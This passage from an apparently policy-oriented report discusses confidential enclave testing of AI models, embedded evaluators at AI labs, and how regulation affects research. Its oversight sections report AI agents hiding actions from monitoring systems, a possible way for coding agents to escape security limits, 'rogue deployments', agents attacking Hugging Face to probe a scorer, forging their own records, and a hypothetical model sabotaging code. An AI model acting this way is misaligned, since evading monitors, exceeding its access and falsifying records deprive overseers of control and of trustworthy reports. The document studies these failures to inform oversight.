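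2. The developer or the auditor rents a machine with such a chip, usually from a cloud company, and starts the agreed software. Whoever rents the machine can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints. This signed list is the attestation, the hardware's proof of which code is running.
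4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected. It can work out the expected fingerprints by building the same software from its published source code. Each side also sends a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor sends the test questions and scoring code. They use encrypted connections that only the enclave can read.
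6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, and a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to one or both of them, and shuts down.

An auditor could learn that a hypothetical model K hid a flaw in its code in 3 of 200 trials, without the developer learning anything about the 200 tasks.

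The developer and the auditor agree before the test on what it will output. A single failure rate reveals almost nothing about either side's secrets. But if the model fails, the auditor will want the transcripts to find out why, and these contain both the auditor's task and the model's reasoning. One side will have to compromise, and the choice of which can't be settled by technology.

With an enclave, both sides still have to trust the manufacturer to keep the chips' secrets and not to collude with the cloud company. A flaw in any layer of the software could also defeat the protection.

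### Two trials with real developers

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of test, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AISI. They tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five questions from a public biology set. Beers and Toner report that the test took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could each approve every step of a shared test. Both the model and the questions were already public, so no secrets were at risk.

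In the Google trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026, both sides had real secrets to protect. The testers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had held back from its AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Staff of AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

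Trask and colleagues believe this was the first test to protect both one organisation's secret frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark. They reported no scores, so the trial is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

They also admit gaps in the protection. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that were too difficult to rewrite for the trial, so the program that checks hidden code (step 6) could not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the company that owned the model and ran the cloud also vouched for the enclave.

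Google had little reason to worry about its weights because they never left its own cloud, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to read the questions. The trial is therefore good evidence against the objection that testing must expose the developer's secrets, but weaker evidence that an auditor can hide a test from a powerful developer. AVERI would have had to trust Google much less if the test had run on a machine from an unconnected cloud company, though Google might then have worried more about its weights.

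Model size is another limitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* argued in January 2026 that the technique needed to become much more efficient before it could work for frontier models. Trask and colleagues think that computing overhead, which they put below 5%, is no longer the main obstacle and that legal and code review now take more of the time. Both could be right, because the low overhead comes from tests on single chips and the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues list multi-chip tests as the next step. If a law required enclave tests of a developer's best internal model, developers would have to do something that nobody has yet done in public.

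### What no test of the model can show

Suppose two developers have copies of the same model. One lets it suggest code, which an engineer reads before using. The other lets it start training runs on 2,000 chips and leaves it unsupervised for days. The second use is far more dangerous, but every test of the model would give both companies the same results.

Charnock and colleagues list facts that a regulator would need about internal use, most of which only the developer can supply. Among them are:

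- the tasks staff give the model, such as writing code or generating training data;
- how long it works without human steering;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how;
- which uses the company prohibits;
- how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

A test also cannot prove that the model in the enclave is the one staff use, or that the company has no stronger model elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists two methods, both still being researched, that might help. The first would detect significant changes in a model's weights from its answers. The second would account for how a company used its computing power, which would limit the size of any model it had concealed.

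Charnock, Moreno and their co-authors accept that some of these facts are commercially sensitive. They add that if rivals learned that one company was moving much of its computing power to internal use, they might do the same. They recommend giving the public broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

An auditor with access to non-public information can check the company's reasoning as well as its facts. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to additional non-public material and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative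 one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed without that evidence.

A reviewer who sees the unredacted text can also tell readers whether the redactions hide anything important. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without the redactions. In March 2026 METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text of an Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work inside the company. Such reviews partly answer Hattingh's doubt that auditors could settle disputes over redactions, though auditors cannot force a company to publish anything. METR's *Updates* list two further reviews, in October and November 2026, of Anthropic's August risk report.

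### Reviewers inside the company

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to shut down. No single company could have produced this assessment of the industry, because its rivals would presumably not have shared these details with it.

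Some reviewers have gone further and attacked the companies' defences from within. One METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR announced in March. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, did similar testing at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building.

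The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security limits and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

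The security objection is that oversight adds people who might leak information, but a fair assessment also has to count the security flaws those people find. In three weeks, two outsiders found the flaws described above. Nobody has reported that either of them leaked anything, though a few short visits are not enough to quantify that risk.

The Hugging Face investigation in August shows how much a reviewer depends on the company for data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood colleague planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to METR's public account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers first asked how OpenAI had put together its data, and later pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI produced a fuller set of transcripts for the final visit. The reviewers realised only then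 that a term they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name.

Investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had also researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained small successful forgeries. An official who received only the company's logs might have believed them.

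OpenAI excluded its own investigation, its planned remedies and some related incidents from the review. The reviewers had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It also acknowledged that it did not want to deter other companies from inviting reviewers, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction.

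OpenAI allowed METR's public report to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. The limit makes commercial sense because a rival could train its own model to imitate such reasoning. METR paraphrased some of the other passages and labeled them as paraphrases, a sensible compromise that let readers follow what the agents were doing without seeing their exact words.

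### The argument over what embedded evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, usually for longer than a visit. In September 2026 Anthropic promised such evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

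In October Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought much more control than this. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October the companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. According to one of the sources, the precautions under discussion were to have company staff watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

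By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. The company told Reuters that familiar evaluators would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, saying it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

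The companies' fear is reasonable, because someone with an employee's access could take valuable knowledge to a rival without copying a document, as an official who leaves an agency could. The ban on simultaneous work seems a proportionate answer, although it would be costly for a small nonprofit that examines several companies. Observers have the worse side effect of making employees less likely to talk frankly about safety problems, since a colleague is taking notes.

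Letting a company approve an auditor's conclusions is much harder to defend than letting it remove trade secrets. A company can protect a training method by removing the passage that describes it, and it does not need to approve a sentence that calls its monitoring inadequate. Secrets and conclusions are harder to separate when the evidence for a conclusion is secret. A Reuters source who described past dealings said that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

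More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, fits this condition badly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work itself and has run a joint business group with Accenture since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic said it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

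OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice, including during internal use.
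- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and hopes to return in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

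Apollo's publication terms are the clearest so far. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

| Review | What the company controlled | What the reviewer could disclose about that control |
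|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Release of its own private information. It could also withdraw without public notice before approving any of it | Redactions, which METR noted when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR, test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval of the whole public post | That OpenAI required approval |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of anything not already public | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions |
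| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring, results published October 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information from what was only a broad summary of a 61-page report | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo, OpenAI agreement, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding for being unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's October terms restricted evaluators more than the terms METR had obtained from four companies in the spring, and evaluators seem to have to renegotiate for each new review. Apollo's terms would make a reasonable standard contract, because developers could still remove real secrets and readers would know when a removal had weakened the evidence.

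Critics say the November agreements fall well short of the September pledge. Thezvi notes that they are short pilots in which evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. All three have a grievance against the company, but they worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and know what reviewers had to ask for.

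Under the agreements, Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, which no regulator has been able to investigate. But Transluce may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about the models it cannot test. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Illinois will require an independent auditor to do from 2028.

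## How reporting and approval duties can discourage research

Even when oversight exposes no secrets, it can do harm if a rule leads researchers to drop an experiment, postpone it or take it elsewhere. This loss is hard to measure and easily exaggerated, because an experiment that was never run leaves no record. There are some measurements from microbiology and chemistry, but almost none so far from AI.

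### Six ways to lose research

| Effect | How it happens | Interventions that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Researchers wait for permission to start | Prior approval; audit or inspection only if work has to stop for it |
| Paperwork | Scientists write documents instead of running experiments | All four kinds |
| Fear of liability | Lawyers advise against work that an unclear rule might cover | All four, if vague terms carry penalties |
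| Reluctance to test | A company avoids looking for dangers that it would have to report | Mainly reporting; also audit and inspection, which can bring bad results to light |
| Flight | The work moves to a place without the rule | Mainly prior approval, because the other kinds rarely cost more than moving |
| Burdens that only large firms can carry | A fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's budget | Mainly audit and prior approval |

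Delay harms research most when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose a team plans ten one-week experiments of this kind. It finishes in ten weeks if it needs no permission, in 30 if each experiment needs a permit that takes two weeks, and in 12 if one permit covers the whole series. A report filed afterwards adds no waiting. The objection about delay therefore doesn't apply to quarterly summaries, but it is a strong one against a cap on AI systems designing their successors if developers had to seek permission case by case. As Kwon and Casper point out, a developer may retrain an internal model daily and widen its uses gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to ask for permission.

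Periodic summaries need not take much staff time. In an invented example, if a company wrote four summaries a year and each occupied five people for four weeks, the total would be 80 person-weeks, or fewer than two full-time jobs. At $1 million a job, that is under $2 million a year for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Deciding which experiments to report could cost more than writing the reports. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people affected by US policies on dangerous biological research for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. They concluded that estimates of a review policy's cost should count every proposal that staff screen, including those that turn out to fall outside the policy. A developer that had to decide whether each of several thousand experiments was a reportable use would likewise spend staff time on experiments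 that turned out not to be reportable.

Fear of liability depends on the size of the penalty as well as the vagueness of the rule. California's law does not define "extensively," but a developer can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its framework what it will count as extensive use, such as any use in which a model can edit training code. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Earlier proposals carried more legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that negotiators cut the fines in New York's RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original bill also forbade releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a standard whose meaning would have been unclear until a court applied it.

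Reluctance to test is the most worrying of the six, because it would reduce the research that regulators most want. In another invented example, a test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, and finding the fault early saves the company $5 million. The expected saving is $500,000, so the test is worth running. If a finding also triggers a report that costs $4 million in legal fees, bad publicity and delay, the expected saving falls to $100,000, which is less than the test costs. A legislature can make reports cheaper for the company by keeping them confidential, or it can make the test compulsory.

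California mostly does the first. The 3 sabotage attempts that the hypothetical model K made in 200 trials would not count as an incident there either, because the testers set out to provoke them. Developers still have some incentive to do fewer assessments because they must summarise them, though they also have to follow their own frameworks.

Incident reporting rules can also discourage investigation, depending on what triggers a report. The law firm Alston & Bird reads California's law as covering only events that a developer definitely knows were incidents, which could give a company a reason to end an investigation early. New York gives developers 72 hours to report once they have a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). That removes some of the incentive to avoid investigating, but leads to more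 false alarms.

Arguments that regulation will drive companies away or burden small firms apply better to earlier bills than to current law. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from trade groups and think tanks, warned that the original RAISE bill would burden new developers and make companies hesitate to offer advanced AI in New York. Its main target was the annual audit and possible approval before release. The amended act dropped that audit, and its internal-use duties apply only above the revenue threshold. A company is unlikely to move a research division to avoid submitting a confidential summary, though it might move to avoid needing a licence.

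### What research freedom protects

The legal protection for research freedom, which some opponents describe as a right, is strongest for universities. Academic freedom mainly protects scholars and their institutions from political control over what they study, teach and publish. The US Constitution does not mention it, but the Supreme Court called it a "special concern of the First Amendment" in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967). That decision struck down New York's loyalty rules for teachers, partly because they were so vague that they could deter lawful speech.

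Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. The Court of Justice applied it in *Commission v Hungary* (2020) against a law that had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so a company could not use it to challenge a California statute.

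Article 13's protection of "scientific research" is not limited to universities, so a developer could invoke it against an EU rule. But Article 52 allows limits on the right if they are set out in law, leave its essence intact and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. A requirement to file a confidential report after an experiment would probably meet that test easily. A ban on a whole line of research would need much stronger reasons.

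A company's claim to academic freedom is also weaker because the usual reasons for that freedom fit its research poorly. Scholars need protection because they publish findings that powerful people may dislike and that other scholars can check. Developers' staff mostly work on questions the company chooses, and much of what they learn stays secret. Restricting that work is closer to limiting business, which the Charter protects separately in Article 16 and which EU courts let governments regulate quite heavily. The claim is stronger for company researchers who study safety and publish their results. In the United States, a developer would probably rely on free speech instead, which raises the question of whether research is speech.

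### Research on dangerous pathogens after 2001

The best-known measurements of this effect come from microbiology. In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post, and no law forbade him to have them. Congress responded with rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, it passed stricter laws in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories that held a listed pathogen or toxin had to register, submit to inspections and give access only to people the government had cleared. The clearance worked like prior approval, so these rules were much more burdensome than a duty to report.

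Elizabeth Casman, Beatrice Dias and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared publications and funding before and after 2002 for anthrax and Ebola, which the laws covered, and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that they did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the averages:

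| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for the control, a bacterium the laws did not cover, so the laws cannot explain the full increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

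Even the smaller figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped draft the first version of the rules, objected that the study ignored the kind of research, the price of animals and the expense of high-containment laboratories. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding grew quickly after 2001, and a field may produce fewer papers per dollar while it uses new money to build laboratories and train people. Morse's criticisms are reasonable, but they do not show that the rules had little effect.

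The total number of papers on the regulated organisms rose. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had taken over. Research spread to more institutions. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola.

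In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, more than 20% of researchers on these pathogens said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. In a later survey that Morse also cites, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate the pathogens, though many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Berger and colleagues heard that some institutions had cut staff or stopped the work altogether, but they spoke to too few people to say how often this happened.

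The pathogen evidence gives strong reason to worry that intrusive approval and security rules would discourage AI research, but only weak reason to worry about requirements to report summaries. Pathogen research grew because the government paid for much of it while regulating it, whereas an AI developer would have to bear its own costs. Researchers could not repeat the study at a frontier developer by counting papers, because so much of the developer's research is never published.

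### Chemistry laboratories after a fatal fire

A study of chemists found much less damage. Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, died in January 2009 from burns she suffered when a chemical caught fire in her laboratory. The university system responded with more inspections, stricter procedures for dangerous chemicals and more safety training. Prosecutors brought the first criminal case against a university professor over laboratory safety.

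Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, followed 592 of the system's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. They compared 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals or biological material, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation and so were little affected by the new rules. Relative to the dry laboratories, the wet ones published 0.28 fewer papers a year after 2008, a fall of about 3% that was not statistically significant. Output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered, perhaps because laboratories developed routines for complying.

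The result is good evidence that scientists can undergo training and inspections without a collapse in output, though a comparison group of 80 laboratories could be too small to reveal a modest drop. For AI, it applies most directly to audits and inspections, because the chemists did not need a government permit for each experiment.

The effect on the direction of research may matter more than the effect on total output. At UCLA, the few wet laboratories that had been the heaviest users of dangerous chemicals cut back on flammable compounds and on hazardous ones they did not know well. The closest equivalent in AI might be researchers who deliberately train models to deceive or sabotage so that they can test defences. A rule could steer a company's staff away from those experiments without changing its total output.

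Evidence on prior approval is mixed. Galasso and colleagues cite a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that a 1962 US requirement to prove that drugs work had left the public worse off overall. They also cite a 2020 study of coronary stents, which found that stricter US testing helped adoption by reducing doubts about quality. Neither case resembles approval of a company's internal experiment, because there are no customers to reassure.

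### The missing evidence from AI companies

There appears to be no comparable study of AI developers, and no survey asking their researchers whether reporting duties have changed what they work on. California's law took effect only in January 2026, so the lack of evidence gives little support to either side.

Predictions and cost estimates are poor substitutes for evidence of abandoned research. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". The author instead asked chatbots to act as compliance officers, using Californian privacy rules and a Commerce Department rule as test cases. That gives little indication of what a report on internal use costs a real company. The trade groups' letter to New York mentioned the state's 2,000 AI start-ups and the money they had raised, but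 did not name a project that anyone had abandoned.

Developers' own conduct offers slightly better evidence. Anthropic supported California's bill as a way to formalise existing practice, which implies that the bill added little burden. The duty to report on internal use also didn't stop Claude from leading AI research at Anthropic. By the company's count, the share of its AI research that Claude led rose steeply during 2026, while the duty was in force. The figures can't show whether that work would have grown faster without the duty, or whether the duty led Anthropic to run fewer risky tests.

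### Who a research exemption would exempt

Legislators could answer the objection by exempting research. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 exempted universities doing academic research, provided they did not assign the results to anyone else, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California has no broad exemption of this kind.

The university exemption protects very few people, because hardly any university could reach the training threshold. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to do 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million. The exemption does not cover the companies whose internal use worries legislators. Its condition on assignment also makes it harder for a company to have a university train a model for it.

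The trade groups asked why, if large models are dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, New York's computing project for its universities. The question is fair, because training a model at a university does not make it safer. But the exemption is at least as good a reason to cover universities above the same threshold as it is to drop the law.

The campaign against the act also included a group with university members. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported for The Verge that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, had spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements warned about jobs and the state's technology industry. The Verge asked several member universities whether they had known about the campaign, and none answered.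 The campaign is therefore weak evidence that academic researchers feared the law, especially as the bill already exempted their academic work.

The European Union's AI Act exempts certain research activities, whoever carries them out. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use, so Kwon and Casper argue that the Article 2(8) exclusion ends when a company starts using the system internally. They think Article 2(6) covers systems such as models built for safety experiments, but should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development.

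If K also wrote code for products, research would not be its sole purpose and the Article 2(6) exemption would not apply. But its developer could set up a separate copy that only designed and ran AI experiments, and claim that this copy existed solely for scientific research. If that claim succeeded, the exemption would cover the use that governments most want to know about, in which a model helps to build its successor. The claim would fail under Kwon and Casper's reading, but the exemption's boundaries remain untested.

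An exemption limited to safety research would have a similar weakness. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule that exempted tests of dangerous abilities might have exempted the year's most serious known accident. An experiment's purpose is not a reliable sign of how dangerous it is, because a well-meant experiment can give a model the same access as a reckless one.

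Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. Regulators would find this hard to verify. They could instead limit the total computing power used to run a model, which is easier to check but may catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

The pathogen rules moved towards sorting by danger. In 2005 the government applied the same controls to every listed agent, which hampered work on the less dangerous ones. After a presidential order in 2010, it chose 13 agents for extra security. But Berger and colleagues found that laboratories also spend effort documenting why an exemption applies. An AI developer could reduce that effort by classifying each test environment once instead of every experiment. Work in an environment with no route to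 the internet or to the company's training code could be exempt if someone outside the team had checked that no such route existed.

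## Export controls on foreign researchers as a test case

Prior approval can apply to people as well as to experiments. Under US export law, a company may need a licence before it shows certain technology to a foreign employee in its own office. The law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country. Universities have been subject to the rule for decades. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to Anthropic, a frontier developer, and for two weeks the company's foreign staff could not lawfully use its two newest models without a licence.

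### How the deemed-export rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. Section 734.13 treats any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read.

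A release happens when the foreign person learns the technology by inspecting an item, reading a document or talking to someone. University guidance such as Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. The bureau said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a foreign engineer has permission to open a folder of controlled code, no release happens until she opens it.

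Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt US citizens, green-card holders and protected persons, such as refugees and people with asylum. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency decides the country. These invented engineers all work in California:

| Engineer | Country of the deemed export |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None, because the rule does not apply |
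| Iranian citizen with asylum in the United States | None, because the rule does not apply |
| Born in China, now a Canadian citizen, on a US work visa | Canada |
| Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany, on a US work visa | Germany |

The separate rules for weapons are stricter. According to Boston College, they count a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

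A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign researcher only if the regulations control that technology for the researcher's country, or for a particular user or purpose, or if the bureau has sent the company an is-informed letter. The bureau uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for named exports, and they take effect at once.

Two exclusions take most academic science out of the system. Section 734.7 excludes published information, meaning information the public can get and pass on without restriction. Section 734.8 excludes what arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The idea behind the second exclusion goes back to President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 of 1985. It said that the products of fundamental research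 should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if the government wanted to control federally funded research of this kind, it should classify it.

The second exclusion covers what the research produces, if the researchers intend to publish it, but not controlled technology brought in to do the research. If the weights of the hypothetical model K were export-controlled, a developer could not freely show them to a foreign scientist just because she planned to publish a safety study of K.

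### A foreign engineer sees unpublished training code

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a developer in San Francisco, and on her first day a colleague opens the code that trains the company's models and explains it to her. The company's lawyer would work through these steps:

1. She is a foreign person, because she has no green card, US citizenship or protected status.
2. The code is source code, and she has read it and discussed it, so the company has released it.
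3. The code is secret, so the exclusion for published information does not help.
4. The company does not intend to publish the code, so it is not fundamental research, even if the engineer is doing the same work she did at her university.
5. Her most recent citizenship is Chinese, so the company has made a deemed export to China.
6. The lawyer then looks for the code on the Commerce Department's control list. Software that no entry describes generally needs no licence for China, unless the recipient or the purpose raises a concern.

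The last step usually decides whether the company needs a licence, and for ordinary training code it probably doesn't. It would need one if the file also contained design data for an advanced chip, which the list covers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of some advanced models to the list, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

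An AI developer therefore gets much less from the research exclusions than a university does, but it has had little need of them because so little of what it makes is on the list. An is-informed letter changes this immediately. If the bureau named the training code in a letter covering all foreign persons, the company would have to remove access for the engineer and for her Canadian and German colleagues.

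### What the rule has done to research

The best-documented argument over the rule's harm to science began in March 2004, when the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that the controls might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign nationals. He recommended deciding nationality by country of birth. He also wanted a broader definition of the technology needed to "use" equipment, so that the controls would have covered information about operating a controlled instrument even without the full knowledge of how to install, repair and overhaul it.

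Universities thought the second proposal would be more disruptive, because foreign students operate controlled instruments in ordinary laboratories. The department asked for comments in 2005, received hundreds, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposals in 2006. The comments were predictions by people with an interest in the outcome, and they don't show how many students would have lost access, since the change never happened.

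The department then appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Its December 2007 report concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and should be replaced. It recommended stronger protection for a much shorter list of technologies, and lighter treatment for organisations that had earned trust. But the committee also thought that a person's most recent citizenship was a poor guide to their loyalties, and wanted officials to consider birthplace, past residence and conduct. The report therefore gives little support to either keeping the rule or dropping it. The nationality test has not changed since the report was published.

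Licence numbers are small. In the mid-2000s the bureau handled roughly a thousand deemed-export applications a year and refused few of them, while hundreds of thousands of foreign students and scientists worked in the country. The count could be low because the exclusions work, because many institutions ignore the rule, as the inspector general suspected, or because managers keep foreign colleagues off sensitive projects to avoid applying. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, and the third is the harm that the research objection is about.

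Surveys of foreign-born scientists show a good deal of fear, though mostly of something other than export controls. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 university faculty of Chinese descent in the United States, conducted between late 2021 and early 2022. Some 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% feared doing research, and 61% had thought of leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

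The survey took place at the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to February 2022. Its cases against academics mostly alleged that they had hidden Chinese ties from the agencies that funded them, not that they had shown controlled technology to students. Several of those cases failed. Respondents had also experienced hostility to Asian Americans during the pandemic. The study is strong evidence that investigations can frighten lawful researchers, but it tells us almost nothing about the deemed-export rule, which existed long before the fear rose.

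Prosecutions over access by foreign students are rare. The best-known case is that of J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor convicted in 2008 after he let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on Air Force drone technology. Even his conviction was mainly under the weapons rules. Still, individuals who wilfully violate export law can face up to 20 years in prison. The penalty under California's SB 53 is a civil fine on the company, so a researcher at a frontier developer has much less personal reason to fear a mistake in an internal-use summary.

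### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

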